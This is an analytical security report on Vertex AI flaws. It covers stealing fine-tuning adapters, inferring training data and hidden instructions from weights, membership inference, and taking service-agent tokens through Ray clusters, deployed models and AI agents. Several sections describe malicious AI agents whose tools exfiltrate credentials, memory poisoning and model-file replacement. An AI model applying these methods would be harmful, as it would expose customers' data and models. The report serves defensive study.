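An adapter works only with its base model, the model it was trained on. B and A correct one particular W, so adding them to another model's matrix would change that matrix arbitrarily, or be impossible if the matrices differ in size. Swadha and colleagues point out that an adapter trained on Qwen does not load on Llama, and that no adapter loads on a model that its owner serves only through an interface.

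If the base model is closed and the thief has no access to it, they cannot run the adapter, so Unit 42's warning about replicated tuning doesn't hold at first. But the thief can keep the file, which would become usable if the base model's weights leaked or its owner published them. Deleting the original adapter would not remove the stolen copy.

Gemini is closed too. Anyone with an account can send it prompts, but the interface returns only answers and gives no access to the weights that the adapter has to modify, so the thief would need Google's servers to load the stolen file. The thief could conceivably tune the same base model in their own project and then replace the resulting adapter with the stolen one. But this would require permission to write to the tenant project's storage, and the account in Unit 42's test could only read. The white paper also promises customers "sole access to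 use any adapter models". Unit 42 does not report running a copied adapter on any model.

A thief who could query the customer's tuned model could train an imitation on its answers without the adapter.

Unit 42's claim is correct when the base model is open-weight, since anyone can download it. Google Cloud's *Tune an open model* describes LoRA as one way to tune models such as Meta's Llama. A thief who copied such an adapter could download the same Llama model and add the adapter to recreate the customer's tuned model. Finding the right base would usually be easy, since the information stored with an adapter typically names it.

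The thief could also transfer some of the tuning to other models. Swadha and colleagues gave an AI agent access to a base model and an adapted version that was better at a text-based household game. The agent compared how the two played and wrote instructions based on the differences. With these instructions, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, won 55% of games instead of 5%.

However, the adapter may have contributed little to that improvement. In a longer version of the experiment, agents that were told how many games their instructions won did as well without the adapter as with it. A capable agent could work out sensible household behaviour without it. The adapter made a clear difference when it encoded arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name in configuration files. Instructions written from the correct adapter then produced exactly the right file 21% of the time, while instructions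 written from an unrelated adapter never did. A competitor would therefore gain most from an adapter that encodes choices the competitor could not have guessed.

### What the weights reveal on their own

A thief can look for patterns in an adapter's weights even without the base model. Early work concentrated on image generators. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated how many images an adapter was trained on, with an average error of 0.36 images. The overall magnitude of the weights was a strong clue. Duszenko and Bielak released 100,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, covering 264 subject classes, and showed that the weights contain information about what the training images depicted.

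Attributes of the training data have been harder to infer from text adapters than from image adapters. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on adapters whose training data they knew and tested it on others. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen adapter with some attribute above one without it, which is 50% for guessing. The classifier reached 89.6% for facial features in photographs and 73.7% for the traits of birds, but only 61.3% for the emotions expressed in text. Training it required a large collection of labelled adapters for the same base model.

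Before Google fixed the deployed-model finding, a thief could have built such a collection even for a closed model by repeatedly tuning it on known data in their own project and copying out the adapters by the same method. This would have taken many tuning jobs, and the results in *W2T* suggest that the resulting classifier might do little better than guessing on text.

Other researchers have trained language models, called readers here, to answer questions about an adapter's weights. In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used up to 100,000 adapters to train readers that could describe hidden behaviours fine-tuning had taught a model. They caution that the readers often invent details and currently detect only the most prominent changes. According to its documentation, *LoRAcle*, a public reader for one Qwen model, may describe an event correctly but attach the wrong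 name to it. In the bank example, such a reader might reveal that the bank had tuned its letter-answering model on complaints about card fraud, but its answers would be poor evidence about any particular customer.

That reader also runs inside the base model. A thief without Gemini's weights could not build the same tool for Gemini adapters.

### What the base model adds

A thief who also has the base model can compare its behaviour with and without the adapter, which makes it easier to discover the subject of the training data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about what it learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found signs of the training subject in the numbers a model computes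 as it processes text.

The comparison can also help an attacker who already has a record determine whether it was in the training data. This is called a membership inference attack. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) checked how much better the tuned model predicted a record than the base model did. A large improvement suggested that the record had been used in training.

The tests covered LoRA versions of three open models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B, using sets of 512 training records and 512 records not used in training. For Llama-2 tuned on medical exam questions, the best attack reached an AUC of 77.5% after three passes through the training data. The same attack without the base model reached 68.9%. After ten passes, AUCs in some tests approached 100%.

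An attack with an AUC of 77.5% could do harm where membership in the training data is sensitive, as with a model trained on one clinic's patients, though its result is far from proof that any one record was included. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that fine-tuning datasets are typically small and valuable, and that the change from the base model is a strong sign of membership.

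Getting a model to write out records the attacker has never seen is harder. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each, and checked them with a plagiarism detector. With full fine-tuning and each training text repeated 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training text at a rate above 50%, but with LoRA the rate stayed close to zero.

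The two results are compatible, because a model can become better at predicting a record without being able to reproduce it. But Wang and Li's low rate comes from a test that gave the model no hint about what to write. A thief who knew how a confidential letter began might recover more by giving the model those words to continue.

Memorisation also rises with the adapter's rank and then levels off, according to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), so the small adapter sizes Google offers may limit it. The effect of model size is less clear. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorised much more when fine-tuning changed their weights, but Wang and Li saw no such trend with LoRA. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they are an uncertain guide to what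 a Gemini adapter would leak.

Companies may also want to protect the written instructions behind a tuned model. Swadha and colleagues tried to recover such documents by training a second small adapter that made the adapted model write them out. The results depended heavily on how the first adapter had been made:

| How the adapter was made | Share of instructions recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained to recite the document, at rank 64 | 90–93% |
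| Generated from the document by another network | 39–44% |
| Trained only on answers that followed the document | 1–2% |

For the adapters in the middle row, the best method that wrote a document from the weights without running the adapter recovered about 22% of the instructions. An AI model judged how many instructions each attempt had recovered. A second AI judge scored the 39–44% results at around 60%.

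Swadha and colleagues consider the adapters in the last row the most common in practice. If the bank trained its model only on letters and replies, a thief would probably recover little of the internal manual its staff followed when writing them. The researchers still warn against assuming that releasing only an adapter's weights keeps its instructions private.

A thief might also try to build a substitute for the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for passages that would move a base model's weights towards those of its fine-tuned version, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. This copy reached 80% accuracy on a news-sorting task, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data.

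This method recovers none of the original records, but a thief could train a model of their choice on the substitute data. Morris and colleagues worked with fully fine-tuned models and looked only at changes in the final layer, which LoRA adapters often leave unchanged, so the method would probably need modification to work on a stolen adapter.

### Complete models and the customers most exposed

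The complete custom models that Unit 42 copied would often have been more useful to a thief than the adapters, because they need no separate base model, although Unit 42 presented the adapters as the more alarming discovery. Someone with the bank's fraud model and its server software could run the model on a private computer and try invented card payments until they found a kind that it scored as legitimate. The bank could not detect these attempts because they would not reach its endpoint.

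Full fine-tuning of an open language model also produces a complete model. Google Cloud currently offers only full fine-tuning for two of the smaller Llama models. If a customer tunes and deploys one of them, anyone who copies the files has the whole model and doesn't need a separate base model.

The customers with the most to lose were therefore those whose complete models were valuable in themselves, either as products or as defences that criminals would like to study. Customers with adapters for open-weight models were almost as exposed, since a thief could download the base model. In both groups, training data would have been most at risk if the customer had trained for many passes on a small set of sensitive records.

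Customers who had tuned one of Google's closed models faced less immediate risk. A thief could not have run their adapters without the base model, and the published methods for analyzing text adapters without it reveal little. The main risk to these customers is that the base model is later released or leaked, which would make a stolen adapter usable.

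## What Google changed, and how far the findings reached

The only public evidence that Google fixed the two flaws is a sentence from Unit 42, which wrote that it had shared its findings with Google and that Google had "since implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues". Unit 42 did not describe the fixes or give dates for them or for its disclosure to Google. It also did not report running either attack again afterwards.

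Five news outlets that covered the findings all reported that Google had fixed the flaws, but none of them quoted Google. Montalbano's Dark Reading story, *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs*, simply quotes Unit 42's sentence. Abdullahi (2024), in *Google Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Customer Data*, credits Google with "swift action" but gives no dates. According to The Hacker News, the fixes followed responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a company about a flaw privately before publishing it. Google therefore had some warning, which could have been anything from a few weeks to most of a year.

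### When the tests and the repair took place

A few dates are visible in Unit 42's screenshots and file names, and they narrow the period somewhat.

| Date | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Version label on three server images in the tenant project | The researchers found the images on or after this date |
| 8 December 2023 | Creation date of an evaluation of the model that the researchers exported | They took the screenshot on or after this date |
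| Not published | Unit 42 told Google about the flaws | Probably between 8 December 2023 and 12 November 2024 |
| Not published | Google made its fixes | Between Unit 42's disclosure and 12 November 2024 |
| 12 November 2024 | Unit 42 published its report and wrote that the fixes were in place | Both repairs were complete by this date |

In November 2024 the researchers described the flaws as "recently uncovered", but the screenshot suggests that they may have been at work up to eleven months earlier. Its date shows only when someone evaluated the model, so they could have taken the screenshot much later. Another screenshot shows that parts of one cluster were 85 days old when the researchers listed them, but this would help date the work only if the cluster's start date were public.

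All these traces come from the deployed-model finding. Unit 42 says it found the custom-job flaw first, so it may have reported that flaw to Google earlier.

It is also unclear how long the flaws existed before anyone noticed them, so a customer checking old logs for signs of an attack would not know which months to search.

### Security bulletins and CVE numbers

Cloud companies announce many flaws in security bulletins, often with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for the flaw. Google Cloud publishes a general list, *Security bulletins*, and separate pages for individual products. The *Security bulletins* page for Vertex AI, now called Agent Platform, held only four notices as of September 2026, two from October 2023 and two from 20 February 2026. Unit 42 probably tested, reported and published the deployed-model finding entirely between those dates.

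The two findings' absence from the Vertex AI page isn't conclusive, because Google announces some Vertex AI flaws elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform's generative AI services include a December 2024 notice that is missing from that page. The findings don't appear in those bulletins either, or in the general list's entries from September 2023 to May 2025 and from February to October 2026. The latest of these entries are in the feed of Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*. The general list skips two numbers from around March 2024, though nothing connects them with Vertex AI.

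Unit 42 gives no CVE number for either flaw, so probably neither has one.

Google's policy at the time partly explains this. Kovacs, in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, reported that Google Cloud would start assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers did not need to act. Google apparently announced the change on 12 November 2024, the day Unit 42 published its report. Microsoft had adopted a similar policy that June. Cyber Security News describes Google's change as effective immediately, but nothing suggests that Google applied it to flaws it had already fixed. Google has not published a severity rating for either Vertex AI flaw, so they might not have qualified anyway.

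However, Google sometimes published more than this policy required. On 6 December 2024, less than four weeks later, it issued a bulletin about another flaw in Vertex AI. Users could misuse a field meant for a media file's address to send data past VPC Service Controls, a barrier that customers set up to keep data from leaving. Google rated the flaw as medium severity and customers did not have to do anything, but Google still assigned it a CVE, CVE-2024-12236, and described the flaw and the fix.

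Google had also explained a repair in detail before the policy changed. In April 2024 it announced critical flaws in Looker, its data-analysis product, without a CVE number, and listed its fixes, which included removing privileges that allowed access across customers and replacing exposed secrets. But Google had to notify customers who run Looker on their own machines, because they needed to update it. It had no such reason to disclose the Vertex AI flaws if it could repair them entirely on its own side.

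A flaw in Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, is a closer comparison. BeyondMachines' *ImageRunner* describes how Google began checking that a person deploying a container had permission to read its image. Google warned affected customers in late November 2024, documented the change in its release notes, and finished rolling it out on 28 January 2025. Google had a practical reason to be open about the change, because the new check could break existing deployments.

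By 2026, Google was publishing notices about flaws that resemble the custom-job finding. Cloud Build, which builds software from source code, had checked whether its service agent could read certain stored secrets, but not whether the person making the request could. Google rated that flaw low severity but still published a bulletin. In Integration Connectors, which links Google Cloud to other software, an attacker could attach a service account without authorisation and take over a project. Google patched this in December 2025 and published a bulletin with a CVE number almost nine months later. Google could therefore still publish a notice about the 2024 findings, although two years have passed.

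Four weeks before Unit 42 published its report, Google's security chief, Venables (2024), urged AI vendors in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* to share vulnerability research. Unit 42's report made the attacks public, but customers still lack the information that only Google could provide, such as what Google changed and when.

### What the current documentation suggests

According to Google Cloud, training containers still run as the Custom Code Service Agent by default, and in July 2026 that agent still had every permission Unit 42 had named. Google therefore doesn't seem to have fixed the custom-job flaw by giving jobs a weaker default identity.

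Google's guide describes a situation much like the one in the custom-job finding, where a customer wants many people to launch jobs in one project but wants to limit each person's jobs to certain tables or buckets. Google advises the customer to specify a different service account for those jobs. This suggests that Google considers the agent's broad access part of the design, and that the "specific issues" it fixed were narrower.

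The lack of an announcement supports this reading. Many customers' training jobs probably depend on the agent's access to stored data. If Google had removed that access, some of those jobs would have failed, and Google would have needed to warn customers as it did with Cloud Run.

Google could have made a narrower repair by closing the internal image repositories to the agent, without customers noticing. It could also have limited the scopes of the agent's tokens. XM Cyber found such limits in 2026, but they may have been there all along. If they were Google's only repair, someone with permission to start a custom job could still read the customer's data, because the limited tokens still allow access to Cloud Storage and BigQuery.

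The evidence about the deployed-model flaw is more mixed. Google advises relying on the default serving account only to read the container's model files. Google may have written this after restricting each container to its own model's files, but the advice would also make sense if the account had much broader access that Google wanted to be free to remove later. In Hadad's 2026 test, the account could read other models' files, so a complete and lasting restriction is unlikely.

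According to the guide, Vertex AI downloads container images with "the default service account", even if the customer has chosen another account for the container. If this is the serving account, Google cannot have removed all of the account's access to images, but it could have limited that access to the repository for one deployment.

The wording may also date from the revision that followed Unit 42's later research, which would make it newer than the repair. In any case, documentation is weak evidence about a security repair, because an account can have permissions that the documentation omits. A customer could learn more by deploying two harmless models in a test project and checking whether one can read the other's files.

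### Whose models and data the researchers reached

Unit 42 carried out both attacks in its own project. Several teams used that project, so the deployed-model test was a realistic check of whether Vertex AI isolated one team's models from another's.

| Boundary | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Between a user's permitted data and other data in the customer project | They read and exported data they should not have been able to reach |
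| Between one deployed model and the others from the same customer project | They copied images, model files and adapters |
| Between a customer and Google's internal image repositories | They downloaded restricted images but could not determine the full extent of their access |
| Between one customer and another | They report no access to another customer's data or models |
| Between reading deployed models and changing them | They had read-only access, and their attempts to change things in the cluster failed |

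The copied models all came from one customer. The layout of Vertex AI helps explain this, since an account with access to only one tenant project would not find other customers' models there. Unit 42 does not report trying to reach another customer's tenant project, so its findings neither suggest nor rule out that customers could steal one another's models.

Google has described the risk differently for a flaw that did cross from one customer to another. In February 2026 it announced a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for comparing training runs, that allowed "cross-tenant remote code execution, model theft, and poisoning". An outsider could exploit it without logging in, whereas both 2024 attacks began with code running in the victim's own jobs or models.

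Unit 42 mentions no criminal use of either 2024 flaw, and it is unclear whether anyone looked for it. Google said in the Looker bulletin that it had found no evidence of exploitation, but it has not published a similar statement about these flaws. Customers would have had trouble investigating, because the copying took place in a tenant project they seldom see.

### Errors in press coverage

Techzine's *Vertex AI vulnerabilities left Google customers exposed* went furthest beyond the evidence by claiming that the flaws made it possible to replace customers' language models with malicious variants. The account in the deployed-model test had read-only access. The researchers did deploy a malicious model, but alongside the others, without replacing any of them.

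The service agent in the custom-job finding could overwrite stored files, so an attacker might also have been able to replace a model by altering its files in the customer's own bucket and waiting for someone to deploy them. Unit 42 did not test this, and Techzine does not describe it. Techzine calls the poisoned model a language model, but the researchers had altered an ordinary machine-learning model.

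Montalbano's article refers to a flaw in Vertex AI's "malicious model" feature, but Vertex AI has no such feature. The phrase comes from Unit 42's name for the attack. The article also makes the two findings sound like stages of a single attack, in which the researchers broke in through a custom job and then deployed the poisoned model. But someone who could deploy a model did not need the custom-job flaw.

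Several headlines implied that outsiders had obtained real customers' data. In Abdullahi's headline, the vulnerability "exposes customer data", though the article refers more carefully to models that the flaws "may have exposed". In Montalbano's, the bugs leak companies' language models. Unit 42 reports copying models only from its own project, and its evidence of copying language models consists of adapters. SC Media reported more accurately that the researchers worked in a test environment and that the malicious model gave them read-only access.

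Some of the exaggeration began with Unit 42. In its summary, Unit 42 claimed access to "all data services in the project", a phrase that The Hacker News quoted and other outlets paraphrased. In its detailed account, it described access to data in only two services, Cloud Storage and BigQuery. A customer with records in Cloud SQL could have concluded from the summary that a custom job could read them, but Unit 42 did not show this.

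## Where other Vertex AI components lend their identity to customer code

Like custom jobs, Ray clusters, deployed AI agents and serving containers in Vertex AI run customers' code under accounts that Google created. In the first half of 2026, researchers published ways of taking tokens from all three. They did not set out to retest the 2024 repairs, but in the Ray study they obtained a token for the same service agent as in the custom-job finding, and in the serving-container study they obtained one for the same account as in the deployed-model finding.

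### A root shell for read-only users

Ray is an open-source library for spreading a computation over many machines. Vertex AI offers it as a managed service, in which one machine, the head node, coordinates the rest of the cluster. Google keeps ordinary workloads off the head node, but Shparaga and Hasson found that Vertex AI automatically attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to it. Google Cloud lists Ray application code among that agent's uses, so customers could have known it was attached.

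They would have been less likely to guess that a user with read-only access could get onto the machine. The console page for a cluster has a link labelled "Head node interactive shell". Shparaga and Hasson found that opening it requires only two permissions, `aiplatform.persistentResources.list` and `aiplatform.persistentResources.get`, which let a user list clusters and view their details. Both are in the Vertex AI Viewer role. The shell ran as root, the account with full control of a machine, and from there the user could get the service agent's token from the metadata server.

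This attacker starts with less access than the one in the custom-job finding. Suppose the bank gives an auditor the Viewer role and no access to any bucket or dataset. The auditor would gain all 13 of the agent's permissions, provided the token's scopes covered them, whereas Mira, the junior data scientist, gained only 7 because she already had the other 6. An investigator looking for a suspicious training job would find none, because the auditor would not have started one.

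An attacker can also keep access longer on a Ray cluster than in a custom job, because a job's shell closes when the job ends, while a cluster runs until someone deletes it. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advises customers to delete and recreate clusters at least every 30 days, which suggests that many run for weeks.

Shparaga and Hasson also tested what the token could do. Its scopes blocked IAM operations but allowed reading and writing in Cloud Storage and BigQuery, and also covered the project's logs. A Viewer could therefore access the data but could not use this token to request a token for a more powerful account.

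Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. That answer seems inconsistent with Google's rules for similar access elsewhere. Google also offers a shell for ordinary training jobs, and according to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, anyone who opens one needs permission to create, view and cancel custom jobs. If the customer has attached its own service account to the job, the person also needs permission to act as that account. Under these rules the shell adds little risk, because anyone allowed to open it could already start a job under the same identity, which a Viewer could not do.

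Google also tells customers that connecting to a Ray cluster through its public endpoint requires at least the User role. The shell link let Viewers in, even though their role is below that minimum. Google may have meant only that it intends the service agent to be on the head node, and may have left the product team to decide whether Viewers should have access. XM Cyber's account doesn't make this clear.

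Google's documentation mentions no fix or new permission check since then. *Monitor your Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which uses the product name Google introduced in April 2026, still directs users to the same link for debugging. It then refers them to the general shell instructions, which include the three custom-job permissions. If Google now enforces those permissions on Ray head nodes, the Viewer role is no longer enough to get in. But the instructions were written for training jobs, and XM Cyber got in with a Viewer account that lacked those permissions. A customer with a cluster could find out by trying the link from a test account that has only the Viewer role.

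### Permission to update an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, and a tool is usually a function that a developer has written, such as one that converts currencies. Agent Engine, which Google now calls Agent Runtime, is the part of Vertex AI that runs these programs. By default they run under the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. (The AI agent is the customer's program, and the service agent is Google's account.)

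XM Cyber's second route starts with `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`, the permission to update an existing AI agent. Shparaga and Hasson put a reverse shell inside a currency-conversion tool and updated the agent with it. The shell opened the next time a question triggered the tool, and that question could have come from the attacker or an ordinary user. An update normally requires the developer to upload code to a storage bucket first, but they found that a public bucket in any account would work, so an attacker needs no storage permissions in the customer's project.

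With the service agent's token, an attacker could read every chat session, the memories that AI agents keep between sessions, and the files in the project's buckets. The token also allows every other operation on memories, including creating and changing them, so an attacker might be able to plant false information for an AI agent to use later. XM Cyber does not report trying this. Google's "working as intended" response also covered this route.

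### What a deployed AI agent's token could read

Two months later, in March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported reaching the same service agent by a different method. This research is separate from XM Cyber's similarly titled *Double Agent*. The attacker does not need permission to change anything if a customer deploys a malicious AI agent, perhaps a ready-made one that a developer found online. Unit 42 built an AI agent with a tool that requested the service agent's token from the metadata server and returned it in the reply.

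The token gave read access to every bucket in the customer project. Unit 42 and XM Cyber list the same four storage permissions, and none of them allows writing. So the Reasoning Engine Service Agent is less dangerous to stored data than the Custom Code Service Agent, which can also change and delete files, but it can still read far more than most AI agents need. If the bank deployed an agent to answer customers' letters, the agent might need only a single bucket of templates, but its default account could also read the payroll files.

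The service agent's token also gave access to some of Google's own repositories, whose names Unit 42 found in Agent Engine's deployment logs. Google refused access to an ordinary customer account, but with the token the researchers downloaded container images that form the core of the runtime. They could also list the repositories' contents, which revealed many restricted images they had not known about.

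In 2024, Unit 42 could not tell how much of Google's internal software a custom job exposed, partly because it would have needed the name of every repository. Here, some names appeared in the logs and more in the listings. The full extent of the exposure is still unknown, but this shows that the mistake of giving a service agent access to internal images was not confined to custom jobs.

The tenant project's buckets contained the AI agent's deployment files, including a build file that named internal Google projects and buckets. Unit 42 tried to open one of those buckets but could not. Another deployment file held the agent's code in the pickle format, and unpacking it revealed some of Google's internal source code.

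Unit 42 warns that anyone who could alter the pickle file might gain a lasting way to run code inside the AI agent, but it did not test this. The stolen token may not have been enough to alter the file, because the storage permissions Unit 42 lists for the customer project are read-only, and it does not report having write access to the tenant project.

In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which resources, accounts and agents Vertex AI uses, and it recommended that customers attach their own service account. It also changed the process for deploying AI agents, so Unit 42's published code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say whether that change removed the service agent's access to all the buckets.

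Unit 42 also asked Google whether someone could modify or replace the base images that Google uses in production, which might have let an attacker run code in other customers' projects. Google confirmed that controls prevent the service agent from altering the images and that nobody can override those controls. Unit 42 treats this as settled, but it describes a review with Google's security team and does not report trying to alter an image itself. Google's assurance concerns this service agent, and it probably holds for the Custom Code Service Agent too, since Google would have little reason to protect its images from only one of them, but Unit 42 does not say so.

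Google has since offered an alternative to the shared account. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends giving each AI agent its own identity, an option that was then in preview, but the Reasoning Engine Service Agent remains the default. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, stolen credentials for these identities are "un-replayable", which presumably means that a thief could not use a copied token from another machine. Google Cloud also says that nobody can impersonate such an identity.

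These measures would have made it harder for Unit 42 to take the token out of the AI agent and use it elsewhere. Malicious code inside the agent could still misuse its identity, but could reach only what the customer had granted to that agent.

### The serving account after the 2024 repair

The closest public test of Google's fix for the deployed-model finding came from research into a different flaw. Google's Python library for Vertex AI uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name without checking who owned it. An attacker who knew a customer's project ID could create that bucket first, in the attacker's own project. When the customer uploaded a model, the attacker's program replaced it about a second before Vertex AI read the file, and the poisoned version ran once the customer deployed it.

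The code inside the model then sent out a token for custom-online-prediction, the same account as in the 2024 test. Hadad reported the flaw to Google on 5 March 2026, almost sixteen months after Unit 42 wrote that the earlier flaws were fixed.

| Resource | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Other deployments' model files | Copied from the tenant project's buckets | Read from other deployments' buckets, including one complete model |
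| Adapters | Copied | Not mentioned |
| Container images | Downloaded for all deployed models | Addresses of Google's internal images found in logs; no download reported |
| Kubernetes clusters | Connected to them and listed their contents | Cluster names and system identities found in logs; no connection reported |
| Tenant project's logs | Not mentioned | Read |
| BigQuery in the customer project | Not mentioned | Listed all datasets and tables; read datasets' access lists |

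The first row matters most for judging the repair. Google may have closed only the routes through the clusters and images, or it may have restricted the buckets in 2024 and later undone the restriction by accident. In either case, models deployed from the same project were not fully separated from each other in early 2026.

The empty results in the other rows are weaker evidence, because Hadad was studying uploads and does not report trying to download images or connect to clusters with the token. Hadad also makes a narrower claim about model files than the 2024 researchers, who concluded that they had every deployed model.

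The access to BigQuery is new. It extends beyond the tenant project into the customer project, where a serving container has no obvious need for it. The token exposed the names of datasets and tables and the accounts with access to each dataset, but Hadad does not report reading the records themselves. At the bank, a thief might learn that a table of suspected fraudsters existed and which service account could open it, which would suggest what to attack next.

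The account may already have had this access in 2024. The 2024 researchers tested its permissions on the tenant project, a test that would not have shown permissions granted on the customer project.

The logs also contained the names of clusters and details of other active deployments. The 2024 researchers had obtained some of this information by connecting to the clusters. Even if Google has since blocked those connections, an attacker could still learn from the logs what else is running.

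Hadad's subtitle calls the attack "Cross-Tenant RCE" (remote code execution, or running code on someone else's system). It crosses from the attacker's project into the victim's. The stolen token then gave access to the victim's customer project and tenant project, but Hadad does not report using it to reach any third party's models.

Google gave the report top priority on 9 March and top severity the next day. It released a first fix on 31 March, which added a random string to the bucket's name, and a second on 15 April, which checked the bucket's owner. Both fixes are in the library that customers install on their own machines. They stop an attacker from intercepting an upload, but they do not change the serving account's permissions.

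Hadad mentions no change to the account. Unless Google changed it without an announcement, a poisoned model from another source, such as a public repository, would still obtain a token with the same access. Google Cloud advises customers to rely on the account only for reading a model's own files, but that doesn't stop code from using the extra access while it lasts.

### How much the tokens' scopes restricted them

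The 2026 studies reported the scopes of all three tokens.

| Token | Permissions reported | Scopes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Code Service Agent, from a Ray cluster | Read and change data; obtain tokens for other accounts | Cloud Storage, BigQuery and logs, but not IAM |
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent, from an AI agent | Read stored files and chats; read and change memories | Many Google services, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive |
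| custom-online-prediction, from a serving container | Read other deployments' files, tenant logs and BigQuery metadata | Google Cloud services in general |

The Ray cluster was the only place where the researchers found scopes that blocked a dangerous action. Within Google Cloud, the other two tokens were effectively limited only by their accounts' permissions. If a customer or Google gave either account another role there, its token could probably use that role immediately.

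Unit 42's AI agent could not access Gmail, Calendar or Drive because its service agent had no permission to use them. Unit 42 still considers the broad scopes a weakness, since customers could not edit them. If an employee at the bank shared a Drive spreadsheet with the service agent's address, much as Google tells customers to do when they keep training data in Google Sheets, the service agent would have permission to open the file, and the scope would already allow it. Unit 42 did not test this case.

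A custom job's token may have the same narrow scopes as the Ray token, but scopes can differ from one kind of machine to another.

Even narrow scopes may not confine an attacker who can write files. In Hadad's attack, changing a model file before Vertex AI read it was enough to run code under the serving account. The Ray token allowed writes to the customer's buckets, so a Viewer who used it to alter a model file there might obtain a second identity, with broader scopes, without calling IAM. Someone would still have to import and deploy the altered model, and none of these researchers reports testing this combination.

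### A shared environment in Dialogflow CX

Dialogflow CX is a Google product, separate from Vertex AI, that companies use to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. It belongs in the comparison because it also ran customers' code in an environment that Google managed and customers could not inspect.

Developers can add short Python programs, called code blocks, to a chatbot's instructions. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, reports that all chatbots that used code blocks in a customer project shared one environment on Cloud Run. Varonis researchers used one code block to overwrite the file that ran the code blocks for all these chatbots. The attack needed only `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, a permission that an administrator can grant for a single chatbot.

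From then on, their version handled every message to those chatbots. It could copy conversations and insert replies that seemed to come from the chatbot, such as a request to log in again. An attacker could then restore the original code block so that the console looked normal. Google's logs did not record that the file had changed.

In this attack, Varonis obtained a token for a Google-managed service account from the metadata server, but that account had few privileges. The damage came from the environment, where customer code could change system files that other chatbots depended on. The code also had unrestricted internet access, so it could send data past VPC Service Controls. Giving the service account fewer privileges would not have prevented any of this.

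An earlier flaw in Dialogflow is closer to the custom-job finding. The security company Tenable (2025) found that some chatbot tools ran as the Dialogflow service agent, which had broad permissions. A user with `dialogflow.tools.update` could therefore run programs in Google's Cloud Functions and Cloud Run without permission to run them.

Varonis reported its findings in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. A Google Cloud spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), said the issue was "fully mitigated", that there was no known harm to customers, and that customers did not need to act. According to Varonis, however, both companies recommend that customers check their chatbots for suspicious updates. Neither company knows of a real attack, but one could have gone unnoticed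 because the logs would not have shown the overwritten file.

### The findings compared

Google fixed the upload flaw and the Dialogflow flaw. In response to complaints that a default account had too much access, it mostly defended the design, explained it better or offered customers an alternative. The table gives publication dates.

| Component | Starting point | Identity gained | What it reached | Google's answer |
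|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom job, November 2024 | `aiplatform.customJobs.create` | Custom Code Service Agent | Data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery; restricted Google images | Fixed "these specific issues", according to Unit 42; no details published |
| Deployed model, November 2024 | Permission to import and deploy a model, or a poisoned model that the customer deploys | custom-online-prediction | Other deployed models' images, files and adapters | Same as for the custom job |
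| Ray cluster, January 2026 | Vertex AI Viewer role | Custom Code Service Agent | Reading and writing in Cloud Storage, BigQuery and logs | "Working as intended"; referred to the product team |
| Updated AI agent, January 2026 | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Chats, memories and stored files | Same as for the Ray cluster |
| Malicious AI agent, March 2026 | An AI agent that the customer deploys | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | All the customer's buckets; restricted Google images; files in the tenant project | Revised documentation; changed deployment process; assurance that the service agent cannot alter production images |
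| Serving container, June 2026 | The customer's project ID, with no permission in the project | custom-online-prediction | Other deployments' model files; BigQuery names and access lists; tenant project's logs | Fixed the upload library; no announced change to the account |
| Dialogflow CX (separate product), July 2026 | `dialogflow.playbooks.update` on one chatbot | A Google-managed account with few privileges | Conversations of every chatbot in the project that used code blocks, through the shared environment | Fixed by June 2026 |

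## What the findings show about managed-service identity design

Shparaga and Hasson called both of their attacks confused deputy attacks. The term comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the incident about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), changing inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

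The compiler had the right to change the billing file, but the user did not. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use authority on their behalf that they don't have themselves. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to state which it meant to use for a given file. He did not blame the compiler's code, which was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence.

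### How closely the custom-job finding fits

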